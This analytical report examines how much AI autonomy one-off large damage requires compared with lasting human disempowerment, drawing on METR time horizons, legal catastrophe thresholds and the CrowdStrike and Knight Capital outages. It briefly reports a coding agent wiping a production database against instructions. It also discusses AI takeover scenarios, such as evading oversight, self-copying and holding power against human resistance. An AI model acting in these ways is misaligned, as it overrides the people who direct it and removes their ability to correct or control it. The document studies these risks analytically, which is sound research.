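# One-off large damage and lasting human disempowerment: how much AI autonomy each requires

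## The claim, and how AI autonomy is measured

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as writing and running code, sending messages, and operating other software. It checks the results of each action before choosing the next. People who worry about these agents have two different kinds of catastrophe in mind. One-off large damage is severe harm from a single episode, such as a region-wide blackout, from which humans can in principle recover. Lasting disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future.

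The claim is that lasting human disempowerment requires much more AI autonomy than one-off large damage. On this view, an AI can cause large damage with a brief action, lasting minutes or hours, and then need do nothing more. To disempower people lastingly, it has to keep power after taking it. This requires sustained adaptive action, which means that the AI pursues one aim over a long period and revises its plans as people or events get in the way.

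One realistic case is enough to show that a brief action can do great harm. It is much harder to show that disempowerment requires a long campaign, because that means ruling out every shorter route.

Anyone reassured by AI systems' failure at long tasks is relying on this claim, knowingly or not. If it is right, a short time horizon (the length of task an AI can complete, measured in human working time) offers some protection against lasting disempowerment but very little against one-off large damage. If disempowerment doesn't require long tasks, a short time horizon offers little protection against either.

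### Three things that "autonomy" can mean

AI autonomy covers at least three properties, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Duration is how long the system keeps working on one task. Adaptation to resistance is its ability to change its plan when someone or something blocks it. Freedom from human direction means that it acts without a person choosing or approving its steps.

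Each of these can occur without the other two. A lift in an office block runs for thirty years, but it goes only where passengers send it and can't work around a wedged door. A sheepdog at a trial adapts whenever a ewe bolts, but the run lasts only minutes and the handler directs it by whistle throughout. A car's airbag inflates without anyone's permission, but it does so in a fraction of a second and can do nothing else.

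Sustained adaptive action means acting over a long period and adapting along the way, whether or not a human directs it. For example, a hacking agent could work for months on a government's orders, finding a new way in each time the defenders close the old one. A system can also carry out a brief destructive act with or without human instructions.

Researchers who grade AI agents tend to use "autonomy" to mean freedom from human direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which designers build an agent to operate without its user, and sorts agents into five levels by the user's remaining role. The framework treats autonomy as a design decision that need not match the agent's ability. A company can make a highly capable model ask permission before every step, or let a less capable one spend money without asking. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium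 of criteria and benchmarks, also distinguishes autonomy from capability, and concludes that testers should measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user as well as how well it scores. However, an agent that needs no user could still give up at the first obstacle.

The best-known number in debates about AI autonomy measures capability in units of time, which makes it easy to mistake for a measure of duration.

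### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human working time as a single measure for both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of today. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs.

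The measurement starts with how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. A mid-range task, which takes nine minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the hard tasks, which takes about eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, with a target of a thirtyfold improvement. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks because they had no usable human times for them.

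A task's length is the geometric mean of the times humans took to complete it successfully. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR chose this measure because some people take far longer than others, and it did not want the slowest to dominate the estimate. Rein also said the team ranked tasks by length rather than by how few people can do them because models can already solve olympiad problems that almost no one can, yet they struggle with errands. He suggested that length may be closer to something like the number of actions a task takes, and so to agency.

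Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, with tools and without human help, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set the pass mark at roughly human performance.

Finally, the researchers fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by β. The formula puts time on a logarithmic scale because the tasks range from one second to thirty hours. Going from one minute to two is then the same size of step as going from one hour to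 two.

The formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount, which is clearly wrong for some lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and refitted METR's data, which by then covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rose by about the same amount with each doubling. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

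A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may succeed far more often on some tasks of that length than on others. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

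### A worked example

In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes (162 minutes), and its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. The evaluation is a convenient example because METR gave two points on the curve, though models have improved since then. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models of November 2026 could finish tasks that take a human about a working week.

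The slope β can be calculated from two points, an 80% success rate at 30 minutes and a 50% success rate at 162 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. At 50% the log-odds are zero. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.39 over the 2.43 doublings from 30 to 162 minutes, so β is 1.39 divided by 2.43, or about 0.57 per doubling.

A task that takes a human expert 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, is 2.89 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. Each doubling lowers the log-odds of success by 0.57, so the log-odds for this task are about −1.65, or roughly 5 to 1 against. The model therefore has about a 16% chance of success.

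Although the model's horizon was under three hours, the fitted curve implies that it would still have completed about one in six 20-hour tasks.

That 16% is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, not a METR measurement. The 170-task suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026, shows that people had been timed on only 6 of them. The 80% horizon is not an independent check, because it comes from the same two-parameter fit as the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon had a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. With the slope unchanged, those limits give a 9% to 27% chance of success on a 20-hour task. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests that the true chance was lower than 16%, because a single slope fitted to both a flat part and a steep part will be too gentle for the steep part.

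METR did test the model on two software projects that it judged would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. The model and an early version of it made five attempts at each project between them, and all ten failed. If every attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in six, so the result is consistent with the curve but only weakly supports it. The evidence is even weaker if success depends mainly on the task, as the GPT-5 results suggest, because ten attempts at two tasks are then closer to two observations than to ten.

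The choice of curve matters more than any of this. One alternative treats the horizon as a half-life, with the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work. Under that rule, a 162-minute half-life gives a success rate of about 0.6% on a 20-hour task, rather than 16%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts how Toby Ord proposed the half-life reading in 2025 and dropped it in 2026, after better fits suggested that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. The paper argues that the data don't establish this decline. If some tasks are easy for the model and others nearly impossible, most successes on long tasks will come from the easy ones. The average will then look as though the model becomes more reliable with time, even if its chance of a fatal mistake stays constant within each task. A success curve drawn across many different tasks cannot separate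 the two explanations, so it cannot show how likely an agent ten hours into a project is to get through the eleventh.

### Why the horizon is not running time

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's lead author, wrote that a time horizon measures the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Labour is serial when each step depends on the ones before it. The first common misreading listed in the note is that a time horizon is how long an AI can work by itself.

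An AI agent's running time can be longer or shorter than that. According to METR, when AI agents succeed at a task they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write by trial and error. An agent working at five times human speed gets through 2 hours 42 minutes of expert labour in about half an hour. The phrase "a brief AI action" is therefore ambiguous, because an action that takes a morning can still contain a day or more of expert work, and an AI with a short horizon might well fail at it.

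An agent can also run for weeks without having a long time horizon. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or a thousand copies of the AI) could split them up. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A long campaign would make similar demands, so the time horizon is relevant to sustained adaptive action, though less directly than a measurement in hours might imply.

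It also bears on adaptation, up to a point. Kwa and colleagues reviewed failed runs and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures. For o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, this happened in 2 of 32. Models had learned to try something else. But the obstacle in these tasks is nearly always a bug or a missing file rather than an opponent. Only five tasks in the 2025 study involved an adversary, and in those the model had to write code that would withstand one. An agent trying to keep money and computers against human wishes would face fraud investigators and the police. METR judged in its November 2025 evaluation that this would require much more robustness, in much more complex operations.

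Freedom from human direction hardly varies in the tests. People write the instructions, the agent works alone until it finishes or runs out of budget, and a scoring program checks the result. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how an agent performs when it has to set its own goals, or when a manager checks in every morning. According to Kwa, a three-year horizon could mean that the AI could stand in for a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a boss, or that it could do the whole job with no feedback. In Kwa's view, neither reading is right or wrong, because METR's suite has no tasks with back-and-forth between the agent and a human. Most work that takes people months also involves other people, but every task in the suite is self-contained. The scale is therefore least clear for the long time spans that a bid for permanent control would presumably need.

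### One model, many horizons

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of task. METR's headline numbers come from software and research tasks. Kwa reports that when METR's researchers applied the same method to other kinds of task, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Poor perception is one reason. At that ratio, a model with a 162-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of about a minute and a half to four minutes on screen-based tasks. For making coffee in the real world, Kwa put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, at about two minutes.

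These gaps arise because the measure uses a task's length, in human time, as a proxy for its difficulty. Human time is a decent guide to how hard a task is for an AI only where the AI's strengths and weaknesses resemble a person's. Seeing a cup and picking it up takes a person almost no time, however hard it is for a machine. Developers have also put much more work into coding than into kitchen tasks. Rein told AXRP that METR chose software partly because of this focus, and also because answers are easy to check automatically and programming and hacking are relevant to the dangers METR cares about most. Rein acknowledged that a measure built on the subjects developers concentrate on will overstate what models can do elsewhere.

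Messiness shortens horizons even within office work. In METR's experience, agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2025. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about research work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison relies on a conversion from a different capability index, so the exact multiples should be treated with some caution, but only an enormous conversion error could close gaps this large.

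Ordinary measurement error is much smaller than these differences, but it isn't trivial. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for error in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the variation between human testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

It is therefore hard to judge a risk from a single time horizon. METR's figures apply most directly to an attack that consists entirely of code, the kind of work where horizons are longest. A plan that also needs an AI to win over officials, run a warehouse or keep a secret for a year depends on abilities whose horizons may be far shorter, most of which nobody has measured.

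## What separates one-off damage from lasting disempowerment

How much autonomy an AI needs to cause a catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe, and people use that word for anything from a billion-dollar cyberattack to the end of human history. Legislators and AI companies have set numerical thresholds for large damage, but lasting disempowerment has only verbal definitions, which differ on whether the loss of power must be permanent and who must suffer it.

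### How much damage counts as large

California's SB 53, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025 and effective January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk" (New York Law Journal, 2025). The law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident to which an AI model materially contributed (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

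The law also requires the model to have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Helping with a weapon takes hardly any autonomy, because the model only has to answer a person's questions. A chatbot that talked someone through making a nerve agent in one afternoon could meet the threshold, unless the information was already public in much the same form.

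The original text of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement in March 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's definition almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement. If a model stole $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year, the $2 billion total would pass the original threshold, but under the new text the thefts would count only if a court treated them as one incident.

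OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, sets a far higher threshold than California does. It counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if that means only 2,000 people or $200 billion, it is 40 times California's number of casualties and 200 times its dollar amount. OpenAI also counts economic damage, while California counts damage to property, so a long blackout that stopped a region's factories but damaged little property would be easier to count under OpenAI's definition.

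OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the framework on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it complies with new laws, has its own definition of catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks' definitions may differ.

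The Preparedness Framework has criteria for the timing of a harm as well as its size. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or would have no feasible way to remedy it. A massacre that lasts an hour and a slow decline that nobody can stop would both qualify. Grouping them makes sense for OpenAI's purposes, because in both cases it would be too late to add safeguards afterwards. But the criterion doesn't distinguish one-off damage from lasting disempowerment, the two outcomes this report compares.

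All these thresholds are minimums, so human extinction would meet every one of them, as would a machine coup that killed several thousand people in a day. A bloodless, permanent transfer of power that cost nobody any money would meet none. The thresholds therefore help us decide whether damage is large, but not whether it is one-off. That depends partly on whether humans can recover, meaning that the survivors can rebuild and still govern themselves.

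### Preparation, execution and harm

One-off damage involves three lengths of time: how long the attack takes to prepare, how long it takes to carry out, and how long the harm lasts. Calling the damage the result of a "single act", as people often do, obscures the differences between them.

An AI agent attacking a power grid might spend six weeks studying the operator's control systems and writing code for that particular equipment, then send the commands in four minutes. The attack would be brief only if the preparation weren't counted. The region could then have no electricity for nine days, and some factories could take a year to reopen.

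Those six weeks matter a great deal for an argument about time horizons, because they contain most of the difficult work. If the AI did all of that work alone, it may have needed a long time horizon to cause a four-minute disaster, but it needed almost none if a human team did the preparation and used the AI only for the last step. Either way, the AI did not have to outlast an opponent, because the engineers at the grid company did not know about the preparation and the damage was done by the time they started to respond. Holding power does require outlasting opponents, even when the total amount of work is similar.

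How long a harm lasts may have nothing to do with the AI's abilities. A burned-out electrical transformer stays broken until somebody replaces it, and a virus spreads without further help from whoever released it. Other harms stop when the attacker stops. For example, an AI that had locked a hospital out of its computers might have to keep blocking technicians' attempts to get back in. Two outages of the same length could therefore require very different amounts of sustained adaptive action.

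Legal definitions don't help much with this distinction. "Single incident" in the California and New York laws puts no limit on preparation time. OpenAI's word "instantaneous" refers to how soon people feel the harm, so an attack that took years to plan could still qualify.

### Losing the future

Accounts of the worst outcomes come mainly from philosophy. In a 2014 book on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom described an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or would otherwise "permanently and drastically" destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. Toby Ord's similar 2020 account concerns the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On both accounts, an existential catastrophe must be permanent as well as terrible, so a war that killed a billion people would not be one if civilisation later recovered its potential.

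Lasting disempowerment overlaps with existential catastrophe but isn't the same thing. Bostrom and Ord are concerned with how good the future could be, while disempowerment is about who decides what it will be like. A permanent and brutal human dictatorship could ruin the future while leaving a human in charge. AI systems might also take over permanently and then run the world rather well. Humans would have lost control, but it is less clear that this would be a catastrophe on Bostrom's wording, since the AI systems might themselves count as intelligent life that originated on Earth.

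In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't. Legitimacy matters because plenty of power is harmless. A good basketball coach, for example, decides who plays where, but the players aren't disempowered, because the coach acts with their consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a decent life, for instance by finding food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

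People could suffer one of these without the others. The residents of a well-run human zoo would be disenfranchised, but they would have enough to eat and might have good friends. After a terrible famine, people might still hold elections but be unable to build decent lives. Disenfranchisement comes in degrees, because humans can have more or less influence over where civilisation is going.

Lasting disempowerment is closest to permanent disenfranchisement. Permanence is an extra condition, because none of Bales's three forms has to be permanent. Extinction is the limiting case, since no people would be left to influence anything. Bales also argues that the most radical forms would require AI systems to have extreme power, which affects how hard those forms would be to bring about.

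### Two meanings of "loss of control"

Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", and they differ on whether it has to be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared two definitions that came out of wide consultation. The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses the term only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a loss that lasts only a day.

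Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. The user had failed to direct it reliably, so the incident arguably fits the EU definition of loss of control. It does not fit the International AI Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was simple. Policymakers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether loss of control is already happening, depending on which definition they use.

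Even the stricter definition does not require permanence. Stix and colleagues point out that "no clear path" leaves room for cases in which people could regain control with great difficulty and at great cost. The definition also describes how things look at a particular moment, whereas lasting disempowerment depends on whether people ever find a way out. People in the middle of a crisis might see none and then find one a year later.

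Humans can lose control of an AI agent, perhaps for good, without losing control of their future. If a self-copying agent spread to millions of neglected devices and nobody could get rid of it, but it only wasted a little electricity, most people would barely notice.

California's SB 53 uses "loss of control" in a sense closer to the EU's. It gives developers 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, which assumes that the office will still be operating afterwards. OpenAI's governance framework adopts the EU wording and adds autonomous conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Its highest tier of loss-of-control risk, however, covers models that can work alone for extended periods and gain resources "against active countermeasures", which is very close to sustained adaptive action. OpenAI describes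 most of these tiers as exploratory, but it evidently regards this ability as more dangerous than a brief failure to obey.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss, AI systems work against human oversight, perhaps by hiding what they are doing or copying themselves to computers that their developer can't reach. In passive loss, people hand decisions over to AI systems and stop overseeing them, whether because the systems are too fast to follow or because they are usually right. Bales similarly distinguishes AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power, from a world that has become too complex for people to understand or shape.

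The official definitions fit active loss of control much better than passive loss. When a bank's staff no longer read the loan decisions its AI makes, they have stopped overseeing it, but they could still switch it off. Under the EU wording, they may not have lost control at all. But if they have forgotten how to assess loans themselves, switching the system off would close the bank. AI takeover is therefore only one route to lasting disempowerment, and definitions that focus on models that don't follow instructions will tend to miss the others.

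### Severity and persistence

In Apollo's taxonomy, Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). The mildest category, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent.

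The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost. Four of those ended in human extinction. The rest included two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war. To place the 12 on a graph, Stix and colleagues converted each cost into a score:

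score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion gives a score of 100. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion, a score of 62. That figure is the threshold, adjusted for inflation, at which a 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, a score of 71, so none of them was a deviation.

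Stix and colleagues use the same score for both axes of the graph, severity and persistence. They acknowledge this and argue that cost is a reasonable stand-in for persistence because longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. That is true when comparing one blackout with another. But using one score for both axes puts every scenario on the diagonal, so the graph can't show whether an event might be severe without being persistent, or persistent without being severe.

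Two events can have the same scores but differ greatly in severity and persistence. Suppose a blackout costs $100 billion a day for three days, and an AI program nobody can remove wastes $1 million of computing power a day for 820 years. Each costs about $300 billion, so each scores 78 on both axes. Yet the blackout is a short, severe emergency, while the program is a minor nuisance that lasts for centuries. Severity and persistence can therefore vary independently, even if the worst events in the literature tend to be both severe and persistent.

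Lasting disempowerment fits a scale based on cost particularly badly. If AI systems took permanent control and the economy then tripled in size, the takeover might register as a gain. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because its nature is uncertain. Their summary equates strict loss of control with human extinction, although the main text gives extinction only as an example. A scenario in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future would therefore fit naturally in the taxonomy, but the taxonomy doesn't include one.

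Their notion of persistence is still useful. It covers both how hard it is to stop the AI from doing further harm and how hard it is to stop a harmful process the AI has already started. An AI needs to be good at acting for a long time only if the harm depends on its continued action. A pandemic, for example, can persist after the AI that created it has been switched off. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a line of dominoes halfway, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. To distinguish damage from disempowerment, persistence also has to include how hard the outcome is to reverse.

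### Four difficult cases

Suppose an engineered virus kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, and the survivors eventually recover. The death toll would be about 16 million times California's casualty threshold, and this would probably be the worst event in human history. It is still one-off large damage, because people keep the power to decide what happens next. The loss is drastic but not permanent in Bostrom's terms, and bounded in Apollo's.

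The label "one-off" describes how such a disaster happens and doesn't rank its severity. Many people would prefer a mild form of permanent AI rule to a one in ten chance of dying. The disaster also counts as one-off largely because humanity recovers, which nobody could take for granted at the time. If the same virus, released in the same way, led to a collapse from which humanity never recovered, the result would be an existential catastrophe. The AI's part would be identical in both cases, and the difference would be how well the survivors coped. This suggests that we can't always tell from the outcome how much autonomy an AI needs to cause it.

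AI rule that ends after fifty years is harder to classify. Governing an unwilling population for that long certainly takes sustained adaptive action. Someone born at the start would have spent most of their life under AI rule and might have suffered all three of Bales's forms of disempowerment. For much of that time there may have been no clear path to regaining control, in which case the International AI Safety Report's definition would apply. Still, this is not lasting disempowerment, because humans got their power back, nor is it one-off damage, because the AI had to keep acting throughout.

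Some very bad outcomes therefore fit neither category. The case also shows that a long campaign doesn't always lead to lasting disempowerment. People living in the tenth year couldn't know whether the regime was permanent, because that depends on the whole future. They would have to judge how likely it was to end, and how soon.

The choice of definition matters most in a case where a few hundred people use AI to rule everyone else permanently. The AI systems do exactly what their owners tell them, so there is no AI takeover, and no loss of control as either the EU or the International AI Safety Report defines it. Bales would not call humanity disenfranchised, because even a single dictator's whims are a form of human influence over civilisation. But Bales does accept that a group that seized power through AI would disempower all other humans.

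It makes more sense to count this as lasting disempowerment. Otherwise, humanity would count as steering its own future even if one person controlled it and the other eight billion had no say. But this differs from AI takeover and may need much less AI autonomy. The rulers could do the long-term planning themselves and respond to each new revolt, while the AI did millions of short jobs such as reading messages and recognising faces. Keeping control would still take sustained, adaptive action, but humans would do much of it. The rulers would also have to arrange for successors or leave the AI to carry on without them, which would require far more AI autonomy.

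In the last case, a population willingly hands every important decision to AI systems, which do the job well. The relationship may look like the one between the team and its coach, and one could reasonably say that these people have used their power rather than lost it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) took a firmer position, arguing that humanity's control over its own future is a reason to limit how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people.

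Whether handing decisions to AI systems is disempowerment depends mainly on whether people could take those decisions back. If they could dismiss the systems next year and manage without them, they have only delegated, even if they never choose to do so. They are disempowered if they have lost the skills to manage or the systems would resist being removed, even if they agreed to the handover. The first generation also can't consent on behalf of its great-grandchildren, who may want the decisions back. Bales notes that AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly, by shaping what people believe and want, in which case a population's contentment would be weak evidence that it was still in charge.

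This case is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that lasting disempowerment requires much more AI autonomy. The AI systems might work for centuries, but they could do so one ordinary task at a time, and they would face no resistance that they had to adapt to.

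## Whether one-off large damage needs only a brief action

The first half of the claim is that an AI can do large damage in minutes or hours and then stop. The clearest evidence comes from two accidents in which ordinary software, not an AI agent, rapidly carried out mistaken actions on systems where it already had permission to act.

### Outages and financial losses

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, it sent customers a small configuration file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. The file called for 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). When the software tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's tests hadn't caught the mismatch because they accepted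 any value for the 21st input, so the software had never needed to read it.

CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it crashed about 8.5 million devices in that time. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air, flights were delayed or cancelled, and hospitals cancelled appointments. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed. By July 29, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of installations were online, which is within normal weekly variation.

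With 8.5 million machines down, an average loss of about $118 per machine would total $1 billion, the figure in California's law. An hour of a technician's time and an employee's lost morning could easily cost that much, so the total probably passed $1 billion. However, much of it was lost business, and the law counts only property damage. The outage fell far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, since even $200 billion would have required an average loss of about $23,500 per machine.

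The damage spread so widely because CrowdStrike's software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one fault can bring down the whole computer, and because CrowdStrike released the file without trying it on a small group of customers first. Fewer than 1% of Windows machines crashed, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages. Anyone who wanted to repeat the outage would now have to get a harmful file past the early stages unnoticed, which would probably take more time and skill. How brief a destructive action can be therefore depends partly on the target.

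Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. That July it installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned the old program on. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what followed in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old program broke each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count, and it never retested the program, so on August 1 the program kept trading after it should have stopped.

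In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm also had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned.

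The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within a week, investors put in $400 million to keep it in business, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012). They took 73% of the company in return. Meanwhile, the New York Stock Exchange gave Knight's duties as official market maker in 680 securities to a competitor, Getco, and returned them a week later, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight is a Market Maker Once Again*. Knight merged with Getco in 2013.

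The loss was a disaster for Knight's shareholders, but it was less than half of California's $1 billion, and some of it went to other traders, who got better prices. For a financial collapse to happen, one firm's failure has to bring down others, which depends on how much they have lent each other and whether their customers panic. In 2012 investors replaced the lost money and a competitor took over Knight's work. A brief action might start a collapse in a weaker market, but Knight's case is evidence only that one can suddenly ruin a single firm.

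Both accidents were also unusual. Software companies often release faulty updates, but Microsoft describes incidents on the scale of CrowdStrike's as infrequent. The accidents show that a short, unintelligent action can do great damage, but they are poor evidence of how often one will. Neither company wanted the damage, though, and CrowdStrike withdrew its file as soon as it could. An AI agent that meant harm could do more damage with the same access, by picking the worst moment or doing something harder to undo than crashing a computer.

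### Mass casualties

Killing a large number of people usually takes long preparation, possibly months or years, even if the final act takes only a minute. Most routes depend on a weapon that the attacker doesn't yet have. Somebody must obtain materials that governments restrict, do skilled physical work with them, test the result, and deliver it to a populated place, all without attracting attention.

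A language model can shorten the planning, but it can't do the physical work without people or robots. Better planning also does little to speed up deliveries, equipment repairs or physical processes that take a fixed amount of time. The people involved also have to keep the project secret throughout. An AI running such a project by itself would need to recruit them, pay them, check their work and replace any who left. That is close to the sustained adaptive action that, according to the claim, only lasting disempowerment requires.

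Needing several successes in a row makes this harder still. If a project has six stages and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 12% of the time. With a 90% chance at each stage, it succeeds about 53% of the time. These figures assume that the stages are independent. In practice they aren't, because a team good enough to get through the hardest stage will probably manage the others. The team can also repeat a stage that fails, but this makes the project longer, and every extra order or failed trial gives the police another chance to notice.

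The exceptions are mainly cases where people have already built the dangerous thing. A single wrong command to a chemical plant's controls takes only a moment once people have spent years designing and filling the plant. An army that put an AI system in charge of loaded weapons would also have done all the preparation itself. In such cases, an action as brief as CrowdStrike's update can cause mass casualties. Safety equipment that works independently of the computers, or a rule that a person must approve each shot, would make such an action much less likely to succeed.

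An outage can also kill people indirectly. California's threshold is just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a two-week midwinter blackout could well exceed it. The number of deaths depends less on the attack than on how quickly engineers restore power. Killing thousands of people this way would require an outage far longer than a few days, or one that hit hospitals and their backup supplies together.

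### What can take the place of the AI's own endurance

An AI that already has access can skip the break-in, which is often the longest part of an attack. CrowdStrike's file went out through a channel that customers had installed on purpose, and Knight's server had a live connection to the stock exchanges. Companies now give AI agents comparable access when they let the agents change running software or move money. The coding agent described earlier already had access to the company database it wiped.

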